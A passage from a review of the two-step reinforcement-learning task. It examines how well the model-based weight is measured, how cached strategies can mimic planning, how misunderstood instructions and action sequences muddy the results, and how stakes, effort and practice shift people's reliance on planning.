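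A correlation of 0.68 means that differences in the true w account for a little under half of the variation in the estimates. That is enough to detect a difference between two large groups, but not to infer much about one agent. The test was also as favourable as possible, because the fitted model was the one that had generated the agents' choices, which can't be assumed for real people.

Shahar and colleagues examined both recovery and stability. Their 554 participants, aged 14 to 24 at the start, did the task twice, about a year and a half apart on average. When the model was fitted to choices alone, the recovery of w and the stability of the model-based estimates were both poor. Both improved substantially with more trials than studies normally use, and with response times added to the fit. Some of the instability could be real change as the participants grew up, but that can't explain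 the poor recovery, which was measured in simulated agents.

A smaller study seems to contradict this. In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019) tested 20 people in five weekly sessions and reported an overall reliability of 0.95. That is the reliability of the average over all five sessions, or 1,005 trials. The equivalent figure for one session is 0.79, which is still respectable, but an estimate from 20 people is imprecise. The tests were also a week apart instead of many months.

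The usual minimum for acceptable reliability is 0.7, and learning tasks other than the two-step task can also fall short of it. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* reports low reliability for that task's fitted parameters, along with strong practice effects. The parameters for sensitivity to reward and punishment nearly tripled between the first session and the second, three days later.

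Artificial agents avoid some of these problems because they can play thousands of trials without tiring, and an experimenter can restart an identical copy as often as needed. More trials reduce the random error in w, but not the bias from fitting the wrong model.

### Adding response times

A choice between A and B shows which option the person preferred but not by how much. Response time gives some of that information, because people decide faster when the options differ more in value. Shahar and colleagues included response times by using a *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a noisy walk between two boundaries, one for each option. The walk drifts towards the better option at a rate proportional to the gap in value, and the person responds when it reaches a boundary. Another parameter sets the distance between the boundaries, which is larger for cautious people, who take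 longer and make fewer errors. The last parameter is the time needed to see the screen and press the button.

For a choice between two options with no initial bias, this gives the same choice probabilities as the softmax rule, with an inverse temperature equal to the product of sensitivity to value and caution. Fitting response times as well helps separate these two quantities, because choices alone determine only their product. Response times also constrain the value gaps from which the fit infers w.

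Second-stage response times also provide evidence about w. People respond more slowly after rare transitions, and in simulations this slowdown grows with w. A planner aims for the state with the best character, where the choice tends to be easy. A rare transition takes it to the other state, where the two characters are often closer in value. In the data of Shahar and colleagues, the type of transition explained 67.3% of the variation in mean second-stage response time, while the reward-by-transition interaction explained 25.1% of the variation in stay probability.

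Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, found a similar benefit from adding response times to a different fitted model. Their model comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent values an action for both its expected reward and what the agent would learn about the task by taking it. The model computes first-stage values from the transition probabilities, and its only habit is a tendency to repeat the last choice, so it has no separate model-free learner and no w. When they fitted the fullest version to choices alone, the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.6 for only one parameter. When they added response times, the correlation was above 0.9 for five parameters.

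They then compared this family of fitted models with a hybrid that also used response times, on data from 23 people. The active-inference family fit better overall, and it fit roughly nine people in ten better than the hybrid did. AIC and BIC disagreed about which member of the family was best. These results don't establish active inference as the right theory, since the best version also failed to reproduce the pattern of first-stage response times. But a fitted model in which all learning from reward passes through a world model matched these people's behaviour better than the hybrid did. The share of model-free control estimated with the hybrid may therefore depend on which other models the researcher includes in the comparison.

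Response times may be less useful for artificial agents, because a neural network that does the same amount of computation for every choice takes the same time on easy and hard ones.

### Two weights, or a weight that changes

A single w forces a trade-off, because any increase in the planner's share is a decrease in the other. The alternative is to give each kind of value its own strength:

β_MB = β × w and β_MF = β × (1 − w)

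With β at 5 and w at 0.39, the strengths are 1.95 for planning and 3.05 for model-free values. If the model-free strength falls to 1.95 while the planning strength stays the same, w rises to 0.5, and a paper that reported only w might describe this as an increase in planning. Reporting the two strengths separately would show that only the model-free influence had changed.

Grosskurth and colleagues compared eight versions of the fitted model, and the one with separate strengths scored best. For any one person, however, the two forms can describe exactly the same first-stage choices, so the better score presumably reflects how well the assumed spread of parameters across people suits each form. The main reason to use separate strengths is that they are easier to interpret.

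Daw and colleagues also assumed that w stays constant within a session. The earlier theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan implies that w should change with each system's uncertainty, although the drifting rewards should keep the balance roughly steady. If w does vary from trial to trial, the constant estimate is an average that may describe few of the decisions. Some studies allow limited change by fitting separate weights to two kinds of trial, as *Cost-Benefit Arbitration* does for high and low stakes. Letting w vary freely would be more realistic, but a session has barely enough data to estimate a single w, so it can't support a separate estimate for each of two hundred trials.

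### Letting machines look for a better fitted model

When the hybrid predicts someone poorly, that person may be choosing at random or following a strategy the hybrid lacks. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, separate these cases with a recurrent neural network, which learns patterns in a sequence of choices without a theory of what produces them. If the network predicts a person much better than the hybrid does, the choices contain a pattern that the hybrid doesn't capture. If the network does no better, the choices the hybrid fails to predict are probably random.

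They tested this on 300 simulated agents of three kinds, only one of which followed the hybrid model. The network was 86% accurate at identifying whether an agent matched a given fitted model, compared with 70% for logistic regression. They then applied the network to 54 people who had done the task three times. The hybrid predicted people with lower IQ scores less well, but the network's classifications gave no sign that the hybrid was the wrong model more often for them than for others. Ger and colleagues provisionally conclude that the hybrid predicted these people less well mostly because their choices were noisier.

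A neural network can show that a pattern exists without describing it in words or equations. In the past two years, researchers have used language models to write the equations. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, an evolutionary search system. A language model writes short programs that predict choices, the system scores them on real data, and the language model then writes variations on the best ones. Each search tried 200 programs on data from four fifths of the 548 people in the first online sample of Gillan and colleagues. In the final test, DisCo fitted the winning program to the first half of each person's trials in the held-out fifth and predicted the second half.

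The average BIC was 255.2 for the standard hybrid and 221.3 for programs that evolved from it. Guessing would give about 277. The best of these programs kept the mixture of values and its weight w. It added a gradual decay of all values and a bias against repeating a choice that had just gone unrewarded.

The size of the gain is partly due to a weak baseline. Kwon and colleagues used a simplified hybrid with only three parameters, which left out both λ and choice stickiness, so the evolutionary search may have been restoring something that the full hybrid already contained. Searches that started from a purely model-free program did just as well, with an average score of 221.2. The best program from those searches has a learning rate, an inverse temperature and a decay factor, but no w. A fitted model evidently doesn't need to measure planning to predict well in this task.

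DisCo also shows that automated search can produce invalid programs. It normally rejects any program that uses random numbers or the choice it should predict. When Kwon and colleagues switched off this check and a second one that removes redundant parameters, searches that started from the model-free program reached a seemingly excellent average score of 158, but 17.8% of the accepted programs gave different predictions for the same input, and 2.5% used the choice they should have predicted. GeCCo, an earlier system without such checks, produced a valid final program for the two-step task in only three of five runs.

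Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, also used the internal activity of a language model that simulated people's choices. They looked for people whose choices the language model predicted better than the hybrid model did, identified the groups of internal features linked to that advantage, and had AI agents turn the findings into new equations. The resulting fitted model allows for missed responses, longer-lasting effects of past trials, a changing balance between model-based and model-free control, and sudden rule-like switches.

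The four additions to the original hybrid lowered its AIC on new data from 268.8 to 262.5 in one group of 206 people and from 478.3 to 466.0 in another group of 100, a reduction of only 2 to 3%. A search that used the same agents' behaviour but not their internal activity reached 268.7 and 473.5, so the internal activity did help. Because the four additions were made together, the improvement doesn't show whether the balance between the two kinds of control changes during a session.

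## When can a cached policy pass for a planner, and the reverse?

The hybrid model gives a weight for any series of choices, whatever strategy produced them. Akam and colleagues looked for cases in which that weight, or the four bars, would be misleading. They simulated agents with known strategies and analysed the choices as if an animal had made them. Each agent played ten sessions of 10,000 trials, so very little of the error they found is due to chance.

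### A version of the task in which planning pays

On the original task, the simulated agents gained no extra reward by planning (0.557 of trials rewarded, against 0.558 for model-free control). People who have heard the rules may plan anyway. According to Akam and colleagues, animals tend to abandon a demanding strategy that brings no extra reward, and instead pick the same option every time or alternate between options. Researchers who train animals therefore increase the contrast between good and bad options.

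Akam and colleagues did this in a *reduced task*. Common transitions occur on 80% of trials instead of 70%, and each second-stage state has a single action. One state is rewarded on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The model-free agent was now rewarded on 59.4% of trials and the planner on 64.9%. Always choosing the better first-stage option would be rewarded on 68% of trials, and guessing on 50%, so the model-free agent's rate corresponds to choosing the better option about 76% of the time, and the planner's to about 91%.

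Planning is now worth the trouble. Unfortunately, the same changes also make it easier to mistake a cached policy for planning.

### An interaction without a planner

On the reduced task, direct reinforcement produced a clear reward-by-transition interaction (p < 10⁻¹⁰), although it does not use the transition and so should produce none. The interaction arose from the preference the agent already had when the trial began.

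Suppose that state a gives a reward on 80% of visits, and that the agent values A at 0.68 and B at 0.32, the true chances of a reward after each choice. With an inverse temperature of 5, it picks A 86% of the time. After choosing A, it has a 64% chance of a common transition with a reward and only a 4% chance of a rare transition with a reward. After choosing B, both chances are 16%. A reward after a common transition is therefore strong evidence that the agent chose A, the option it already preferred. The table shows this calculation for all four kinds of trial, with a learning rate of 0.5.

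| Previous trial | Chance that the agent had chosen the better option | Stays with its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 96% | 91% |
| Rare transition, reward | 60% | 75% |
| Common transition, no reward | 60% | 34% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 96% | 51% |

A common transition raises the stay probability after a reward and lowers it after no reward, as it would for a planner. But when the agent has chosen the better option, it stays 93% of the time after a reward and 52% after no reward, whichever transition occurred. When it has chosen the worse option, it stays 48% of the time after a reward and 7% after no reward, again regardless of the transition.

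The remedy is to make the same comparison inside the regression. Akam and colleagues added a "correct choice" predictor, C, which is +1 if the previous choice was the better option and −1 if it was the worse one. In the example, the logarithm of the odds of staying is then exactly

1.25 × R + 1.35 × C

where R is +1 after a reward and −1 after no reward. The reward coefficient is the same 1.25 as when A and B started equal, and the interaction has nothing left to explain.

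The correction worked in the simulations too. It removed the interaction for the model-free agent (p = 0.67) and left a strong one for the planner (p < 10⁻¹²). The planner's interaction shrank by 32.3% because a planner also begins most trials with a preference. When the chances of reward drifted instead of swapping, a predictor that recorded only which option was better removed just part of the false effect, so Akam and colleagues replaced it with the size of the difference between the two states' chances of reward. Because the predictor C is correlated with the interaction, a small dataset may not separate them reliably.

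For the case in which one state pays more throughout the session, Feher da Silva and Hare removed the false interaction by adding two other control variables, one for the first-stage option chosen and one for the second-stage state reached. They also emphasise how quickly the payoffs change. A published design in which the payoffs swapped with a probability of 0.02 per trial produced the false interaction. Raising the probability to 0.2 in a 250-trial session removed it, presumably because the agent no longer had time to build up a lasting preference. On the original task, Akam and colleagues detected the effect in their very large simulations (p = 0.01), but they think it was too small to cast doubt on the studies of people.

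The main effect of transition can also mislead. Feher da Silva and Hare show that a planner produces one whenever the two states' chances of reward don't add up to one. If both states pay 80% of the time, a reward is expected and barely changes the planner's estimates, while a failure changes them a lot. A failure after a common transition counts against the option just chosen, and a failure after a rare transition counts against the other option, so the planner stays less often after common transitions. In the reduced task, a model-free agent with λ set to 0, which learns an option's value only from the stored value of the state it reaches, also showed a transition effect, but it stayed more often after common transitions.

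### Four rules for the next trial

Correcting the regression doesn't help with an agent that has learned to read the outcome of the last trial as a signal. Akam and colleagues call this the *reward-as-cue* agent. It treats the choice between A and B as four separate choices, depending on whether the last trial ended with or without a reward, and in which state. For each of the four situations it stores one value for A and one for B, and it updates these eight numbers by direct reinforcement. After enough trials they amount to four rules:

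- After a reward in state a, choose A.
- After a reward in state b, choose B.
- After no reward in state a, choose B.
- After no reward in state b, choose A.

Before choosing, the agent only looks up which rule applies. It has no record of where A and B lead. Yet if it picks A, reaches b by a rare transition and wins, it switches to B, as a planner would. The rules still work after the rewards swap, since a state that has just given a reward is probably still the better one, so the agent has nothing more to learn once it has learned them. When Akam and colleagues tuned the agent to resemble the planner, its learning rate was about 0.003, far too low to follow changes every 50 trials.

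The rules pick the better option on roughly 80% of trials, enough to beat both ordinary model-free agents that Akam and colleagues simulated. An animal that trains for months would therefore have the time and the incentive to learn them. There is less to gain on the original task, because a reward in state a is only weak evidence about whether A is the better choice. The reward-as-cue agent produced only a weak interaction on that task.

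A *lagged regression* detects the reward-as-cue agent. It predicts each choice from several earlier trials instead of one, with a separate coefficient for each combination of transition and reward on each of those trials. A planner's state values build up over many trials, so its coefficients shrink gradually for trials further back, whereas the reward-as-cue agent's choices depend only on the last trial.

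### Inferring which state pays

An agent can do better by combining evidence from many trials. The *latent-state* agent assumes that the reduced task is always in one of two conditions, with either state a or state b giving a reward 80% of the time, and that the condition occasionally swaps. The condition is called a latent state because the agent can't see it and has to infer it.

Suppose the agent begins with no idea which state is good and assumes a 1 in 50 chance of a swap on each trial. A reward in state b is four times as likely if b is the good state, so the probability that b is good rises from 50% to 80%, or 79% after allowing for a swap. A second reward in b raises it to 92%. A failure in b then lowers it only to 73%, so the agent still chooses B, whereas the reward-as-cue agent would switch to A after that failure.

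The agent stores the two possible conditions, the chance of a swap, its current probability for each condition, and one response to each: A if a is probably good, B if b is. It does a real calculation before choosing, but the calculation concerns what the world is like now. It never works out where A or B would lead. Akam and colleagues wrote the two responses into the agent and did not simulate how it might learn them, though ordinary model-free learning could supply them once the agent can recognise the two conditions. (A recurrent neural network might come to work in the same way.)

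This agent won about as often as the planner. It also passed every regression.

| Simulated agent, reduced task | Interaction in the standard regression | Interaction with the "correct choice" predictor | Influence of earlier trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement | yes | no | fades gradually, same for both transitions |
| Reward-as-cue | yes | yes | last trial only |
| Latent-state | yes | yes | fades gradually, depends on transition |
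| Planner | yes | yes | fades gradually, depends on transition |

Only a direct comparison of fitted models separated the last two rows, the planner and the latent-state agent. Each agent's choices were more probable under a fitted model of its own strategy than under any of the others. The differences between these two agents were small, particularly on the original task, but highly significant because there were so many trials. The two differ because the planner in these simulations learns about each state separately. A reward in b raises the planner's value for b without changing its value for a, while the latent-state agent treats the same reward as evidence against a.

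Akam and colleagues describe the latent-state representation as a form of world model, which lets an agent approximate planning without simulating the outcomes of its actions. The responses are still cached, and would fail if A and B swapped destinations.

### What well-trained animals do

In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) tried to tell the two strategies apart in 18 mice, which completed 181,323 trials of a task much like the reduced one. After a reward, the mice stayed or switched as a planner would. After no reward, the transition had little effect on their choices. Neither the standard planner nor the standard latent-state agent behaves like that, so the researchers modified both to learn differently from rewards and from failures. The modified agents matched the mice about equally well, and no analysis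 of the choices could distinguish them.

Dopamine responses gave a better test. A planner that learns about each port separately would not change its estimate of one port after a reward in the other. In the mice, a reward in one port lowered the dopamine response when the other port became available on the next trial, as expected if they inferred a single hidden condition. This is good evidence about how the mice valued the ports but weaker evidence about how they chose, because an agent could infer which port is giving rewards and then plan a route to it.

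*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes rats' strategy on a nearly identical task as model-based planning. But the transition probabilities stayed the same for each rat throughout, so the rats, too, could have used a fixed response to an inferred condition.

*Combined model-free and model-sensitive reinforcement learning in non-human primates* (Miranda, Malalasekera and colleagues, 2020) faced the same difficulty, since choices alone could not show how its two monkeys used the task's structure. It therefore calls the structure's influence on their choices "model-sensitive" and reserves "model-based" for looking ahead. The monkeys completed about 30,000 trials between them, and the hybrid model gave this influence weights of 0.86 and 0.88. The hybrid underestimated how strongly the most recent trial affected them, and it fitted better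 with an extra term that raised or lowered the appeal of the last choice according to that trial's reward and transition. That term works rather like the four reward-as-cue rules, although the monkeys clearly used older trials as well.

People in the original experiment had much less opportunity to develop such rules, since they played about 200 trials and knew how the task worked. Akam and colleagues doubt that most human results come from these strategies. Long practice might change that, because a demanding second task normally disrupts people's model-based choices but no longer does so after extensive training on the two-step task. The trained people may have replaced planning with a less demanding strategy that produces the same choices.

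Changing where the actions lead makes such shortcuts harder. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the transition probabilities occasionally reverse. If A starts leading mostly to state b, an agent that has learned to choose B whenever b is rewarding will usually end up in the wrong state. A cached solution still exists, but it needs a response for each of the four combinations of which state is rewarding and which action usually leads there, and the agent has to infer the current combination from both rewards and transitions. A planner only has to update its transition probabilities.

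The same work questions whether response times are evidence of planning. An animal may respond more slowly after a rare transition only because it had prepared the movement it usually needs next, at least when each second-stage state always requires the same movement.

### Planners who have the task wrong

A planner can look partly model-free if its world model differs from the one the experimenter assumes. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that re-estimates the transition probabilities after every trial. It behaved like an ordinary planner when it changed them slowly, but when it relied mostly on the latest transition, the effects of reward and transition became larger than their interaction.

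The surprise win in state b shows why. As before, it leaves b worth 0.75 and a worth 0.5. Suppose the agent, which had picked A, also raises its estimate of the chance that A leads to b from 0.3 to 0.86, four fifths of the way to certainty. It now computes 0.715 for A and 0.675 for B, so it picks A again. It has worked out the consequences of both options, but with poor estimates of where they lead.

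Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated two other misunderstandings of the task. One planner believed that a particular first-stage symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. The other used a learning rate of 0.8 on trials with common transitions and 0.2 on trials with rare ones, as someone might if they dismissed rare transitions as flukes. Both were pure planners, but the regression and the hybrid model classified them as mixtures of planning and model-free learning.

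If every value starts at 0.5, this planner with unequal learning rates stays 69% of the time after a rewarded common transition, 45% after a rewarded rare one, 31% after an unrewarded common one, and 55% after an unrewarded rare one. The regression then gives an interaction of 0.5, the same as for the ordinary planner with a learning rate of 0.5. It also gives a reward effect of 0.3, which would normally count as evidence of model-free control.

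The suspicion that real people do something like this began with a failed experiment. In a short essay also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the researchers recall that they set out to study habits but found people responding negatively to reward, which neither strategy can explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task. Borrowing an idea from a version for children, they rewrote the instructions as a story about magic carpets or spaceships that gave a physical reason for the rare transitions. They kept the original task's reward and transition probabilities.

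Among 45 people across the two stories, the median model-based weight was 0.76 for one story and 0.79 for the other, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a large replication with abstract instructions. The interaction in the regression was 5.9 times as large as in that replication. Reward still had a small effect in the spaceship version, but the effect was about the same size whether the same first-stage pictures came up again or different pictures with the same meaning did. A cached value attached to one picture should not carry over to a different picture, so Feher da Silva and Hare attribute the remaining effect to mistaken planning.

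*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) concludes that properly instructed people show little or no simple model-free influence. It also reports direct evidence that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways.

That conclusion is uncertain because better instructions may change what people do as well as correct what they believe. According to Castro Rodrigues (2022), people who had received no explanation of the task's structure began with model-free choices, and explaining the structure strongly increased model-based control. This result is equally consistent with people starting with a wrong world model and with people relying on direct reinforcement until someone gives them a useful one.

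The story also had a weaker effect on 59 students in Madrid who heard the magic carpet version. Their choices again looked like a mixture, and excluding those who had failed a question about the rules made no real difference.

People can know a task's structure without using it to make choices. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* describes a task in which people had to move a cursor down the screen to uncover the second-stage picture, and could save time by heading straight for the side where they expected it. Some people's movements showed that they knew where each option usually led, even though their choices were not model-based. A false belief about the transitions can't explain those choices, though some other false belief about the task might.

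### Habits made of planned sequences

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, accept that people have habits in the two-step task but deny that cached values are needed to explain them. In their account, a habit is a chain of actions that a person starts as a unit, such as walking to the kerb, looking left and crossing the road. A planner decides whether to start the chain, but once it is running, the person doesn't check the result of each step.

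In their version of the task, people pressed one of two keys to bring up a slot machine and then one of the same two keys to play it. Suppose someone decides on "left, then right" as a unit, gets the less likely machine and wins. They learn that the sequence led to money, so they become more likely to start it again by pressing left, whichever machine had appeared. Their first-stage choices then show the effect of reward that researchers usually take as the sign of model-free control. On other trials, the same planner picks one key at a time, which produces the interaction.

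The two accounts differ about the second stage. If cached values explain the repeated first choice, a win on one machine gives no reason to press the same key on the other. A person who is repeating a sequence, however, should repeat the second key press along with the first. Dezfouli and Balleine had fifteen people play 270 trials each and analysed the trials on which the machine differed from the previous one. People tended to repeat the second key press when they had just won and had also repeated the first (an interaction of 1.02, p < 0.008). Winning alone had no reliable effect, which counts against the idea that people just carried a key's value over from one machine to the other. They also pressed the second key faster when repeating a sequence, and fitted models with sequences predicted their choices better than models without them. Dezfouli and Balleine conclude that model-free control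 is unnecessary to explain these habits, though they allow that some form of it may exist. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) later developed the view that planning and habit collaborate.

Key sequences are a less natural explanation for the behavior of the seventeen people in the original experiment, because the characters kept changing sides, so repeating two key presses would not repeat the same two choices.

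In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) defend the view that people really do mix model-free control with planning. Their test depends on what a person knows at the end of a sequence. If every trial ends with the same picture of money or the same blank, someone who carried out the sequence on autopilot knows only whether they won. Morris and Cushman instead used four distinct endings, whose values drifted between −5 and 5 points. A planner who sees that an ending was worth many points can work out which sequence is most likely to lead back to it. After a rare transition, that sequence begins with the other first step. In their simulations, planned sequences produced behavior that looked model-free in the win-or-nothing task but not in this one (p = 0.57 for the effect of reward).

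The 96 people Morris and Cushman analysed still showed the effect of reward (0.16) as well as the interaction (0.29). Their mean model-based weight was 0.44, and only 16% had a weight above 0.9. They also repeated and sped up their second key presses as Dezfouli and Balleine had found, so they seem to have used sequences too. Morris and Cushman confirmed that each extra point made staying more likely, because the argument would fail if people treated the points as just good or bad.

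A planner could also look model-free if it carried out a sequence of actions while ignoring even how the sequence ended. Morris and Cushman tested this possibility in a follow-up experiment by sending all rare transitions to a single red state, which both first-stage options reached 20% of the time. Because both options led there equally often, a planner should ignore what happened in the red state when choosing between them. People nevertheless tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a good result there. The good result did not lead them to repeat whole sequences, as it would have if they were inattentive planners who credited each sequence with whatever followed. The pattern suggests model-free control of single actions alongside planned control of sequences.

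This answers the action-sequence account well, but it deals less completely with the argument about misunderstanding. Morris and Cushman told participants that rare transitions were random, and excluded 84 who said afterwards that they had not believed key facts about the red state, which left 197. But a participant who believed those facts and thought one first-stage option was lucky would still have repeated it after a good result.

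### What comparing fitted models can exclude

Daw and colleagues found that the hybrid predicted people's choices better than a purely model-based planner. The planner they tested had the right transition probabilities, learned at the same rate after common and rare transitions, and used no sequences. The comparison is evidence only against that planner, because they did not test planners with other beliefs.

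Adding candidate strategies helps if they make different predictions and there are enough choices to tell them apart. The simulations by Akam and colleagues met both conditions, with 100,000 trials per agent, and the true strategy was always among the candidates. Real data may meet neither condition. The mice completed more than 100,000 trials in total, but the planner and the latent-state agent made nearly the same predictions once the researchers had fitted them to the mice's choices.

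A model comparison can also answer one question clearly and leave another uncertain. In Morris and Cushman's first experiment, the comparison gave no support to a pure planner with sequences. But it put the probability at 0.60 that the most common type of person mixed both kinds of control and used sequences, and at 0.40 that the most common type used no sequences, even though the key presses and response times were clear evidence of sequences. In the follow-up experiment, the comparison clearly favored a model in which people chose sequences by planning and single actions under mixed control.

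The best-fitting model in a comparison may still describe the data poorly. Researchers can check by simulating choices from the model and seeing whether they reproduce the patterns in the data. When Feher da Silva and Hare did this for the people who had heard their stories, the best-fitting hybrid gave the wrong pattern for the influence of the last four trials. Such a failure shows that the model is missing something but doesn't identify what. To rule out planning based on a misunderstanding of the task, a researcher would have to fit a separate model for each possible misunderstanding, and Feher da Silva and Hare argue that people misunderstand the task in many different ways.

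## What changes the weight in people, and what does it predict?

If w measures planning, it should rise when planning earns more reward, fall when planning becomes harder, and predict something about how people behave outside the task. These results would not prove that a particular person with a high w was planning, since some cached policies also produce a high w. But if w changed as predicted, it would be hard to dismiss as an artifact of the fitting.

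### A task in which planning pays

The original task doesn't reward planning, so it can't test whether people plan more when planning is rewarded. Kool and colleagues therefore made five changes to it.

| Feature | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Range of payoffs | 25% to 75% chance of a coin | −4 to +5 points |
| Typical change per trial | 5% of the range | 22% of the range |
| Transitions | 70% common, 30% rare | always the same |
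| Options in each second-stage state | two | one |
| What one outcome reveals | a win or a zero | the exact current payoff |

The faster drift matters because cached values can keep up with slow changes. Showing the exact payoff helps the planner, which otherwise has to judge each option from a few wins and zeros. Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations of the five changes and found that no single change did much to strengthen the link between w and reward. All five together strengthened it by a factor of about 230, which is so large partly because the original link was close to zero.

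This version of the task has no rare transitions, so it separates the two kinds of control by starting each trial with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Suppose every value starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and a player takes the red-bound ship from the first pair and earns 5 points. A planner raises its value for the red planet to 2.5, and therefore values both red-bound ships at 2.5. A model-free agent raises only the value of the ship it took. If the next trial offers the second pair, the planner prefers the red-bound ship and the model-free agent has no preference.

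The people who played the redesigned task had a median w of 0.48 and a median inverse temperature of 0.72. An agent with these settings would value that second ship at 1.2 and choose it 70% of the time, compared with 86% for a pure planner and 50% for a model-free agent at the same inverse temperature.

Kool and colleagues analysed 184 people on the redesigned task and 197 on the original, with 125 trials each. The median weight, w, was 0.48 on the redesigned task and 0.27 on the original (p < 0.001). People with a higher w also won more on the redesigned task (a correlation of 0.55), but the correlation on the original was 0.10 and not significant.

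People seem to plan more when planning earns more reward, but this comparison has weaknesses. The two tasks detect planning in different ways, so a w of 0.48 on one may not mean the same as a w of 0.48 on the other. Kool and colleagues also point out that people might plan by reflex when they see reliable transitions or the threat of losing points, without any sense of how much reward planning earns.

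The choices are also harder to interpret. If the red planet has given high rewards for a while, a model-free agent will have learned to prefer the red-bound ship in both pairs, so its simple stay probabilities look much like those of a mixture. When shown the other pair, people were less likely than even the simulated model-free agents to return to a rewarding planet. Kool and colleagues suspect that people forgot, because they had to keep track of six options and had usually seen the other pair less recently. The fitted model did not include forgetting, and it's unclear how this affected w.

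### Stakes and the cost of planning

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration* compared the same people under different incentives. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether rewards would be worth their normal value or five times as much. On the redesigned task, w was higher when the stakes were high. Kool and colleagues report in their later review that w did not rise in a second experiment, which added the same cue to the original task.

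The second experiment makes the reflex explanation less likely. If large rewards simply made people plan, w should have risen on both tasks. But w is hard to estimate on the original task, and splitting the trials between two weights makes it harder, so the experiment could have missed a small increase.

The stakes effect is also a problem for Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory that people follow whichever system is less uncertain, because multiplying every reward by five doesn't make either system's predictions more reliable. Kool and colleagues propose that people keep a running score of what each kind of control has earned in the current task, subtract a penalty for the effort of planning, and favour the kind with the higher score. They suggest that people learn these scores in a model-free way, and so use cached values to decide how much to plan, because working out whether to plan would take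 up the effort that the decision is meant to save.

The theory also predicts that people will rely less on planning when it takes more effort. *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2018) tested this with 98 people. On easy trials, the player chose one of three ships and arrived at one of three planets. On hard trials, the player chose between two space stations and then between two ships, so planning the first choice meant looking two steps ahead. The planets and their rewards were the same in both cases. People relied less on planning at the start of the hard trials, as predicted. But some of them may have tried to plan and lost track, which could also lower the estimate of how much they relied on planning.

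### What people carry over from earlier trials

People don't have to be told that planning is useful to rely on it more. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) gave 140 psychology students a version of the redesigned task and changed only how often the two pairs of spaceships alternated. For the first 125 trials, the pair stayed the same from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group and switched 80% of the time for the other. Frequent switching makes planning more useful because the player must keep applying what one pair has just revealed to the other pair. When a pair repeats, the stored value of the last ship is usually good enough.

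Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the pairs repeated and alternated equally often. Held and colleagues fitted the hybrid model to these trials only, so any difference between the groups had to come from what people carried over from the earlier trials. The mean w was 0.79 in the group that had seen more alternation and 0.67 in the other, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (one-sided p < 0.01). If the weights followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the first group would have the higher w about 61% of the time.

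The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. A regression on the choices found no reliable difference between the groups in either marker of control. Students who had seen more alternation were also less likely to repeat a choice, whether or not it had been rewarded, so alternation may have prevented habits from forming rather than encouraged planning. A single w can't distinguish these explanations, because it also rises when the model-free influence weakens.

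Held and colleagues also note that people may have generalised between the pairs without looking ahead. Someone who thinks of both red-bound ships as "the red one" needs only one stored value for going to red, and would carry rewards from one pair to the other just as a planner does. The redesigned task therefore has a problem similar to the one Akam and colleagues found in theirs, where a cached policy can look like planning if it uses a good enough description of the situation.

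### Load and practice

People should plan less when they have less attention to spare. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which, on some trials of the original task, people had to remember two numbers that differed in value and in printed size. After seeing the trial's outcome, they had to report which side had shown the larger number or the larger print. On these trials, their choices showed a strong model-free influence and almost no model-based one. Using magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in effortful thought, also shifted people towards model-free control.

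Mind wandering may also weaken model-based choice. In *Spontaneous mind wandering impairs model-based decision making*, Liu, Rabovsky and Schad (2023) found that people who said their minds often wandered unintentionally showed a weaker model-based influence on their choices, but no difference in the model-free influence. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had only 32 participants and used a questionnaire about their general tendencies.

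It has been much easier to lower model-based control on the original task than to raise it. In 2016, Kool and colleagues knew of only one successful attempt to raise it, which used a drug that acts on the dopamine system. They argue that people had no reason to plan more because the task didn't reward it.

Practice might make planning less effortful. Economides and colleagues trained people on 768 trials over three consecutive days, after which a second task no longer disrupted their model-based choices. Grosskurth and colleagues ran five weekly sessions without a second task and found no reliable change in the strength of planning (p = 0.76) or model-free control (p = 0.33).

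Their regression appeared to show otherwise, since the effect of reward fell from 0.65 in the first session to about 0.45 in the last three. But the fitted learning rates had also fallen. When Grosskurth and colleagues simulated agents with a lower first-stage learning rate, the reward effect shrank even though the balance between the two kinds of control stayed the same. The regression alone could therefore have led a researcher to conclude that practice weakens habit.

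The two training studies are compatible if practice makes planning less demanding without making people more inclined to do it. Someone with attention to spare can plan on the first day, so practice makes no visible difference. When a second task takes up that attention, a beginner has to stop planning but a practised player can continue. The original task gives neither of them a reason to plan more. Grosskurth and colleagues did not test anyone with a second task, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

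The second study may also have missed a real change. According to its power calculation, 20 people were enough to detect a 55% change in the strength of planning if individual differences were very stable. If they were less stable, 20 people were enough to detect only larger changes. The studies also spaced their sessions differently.

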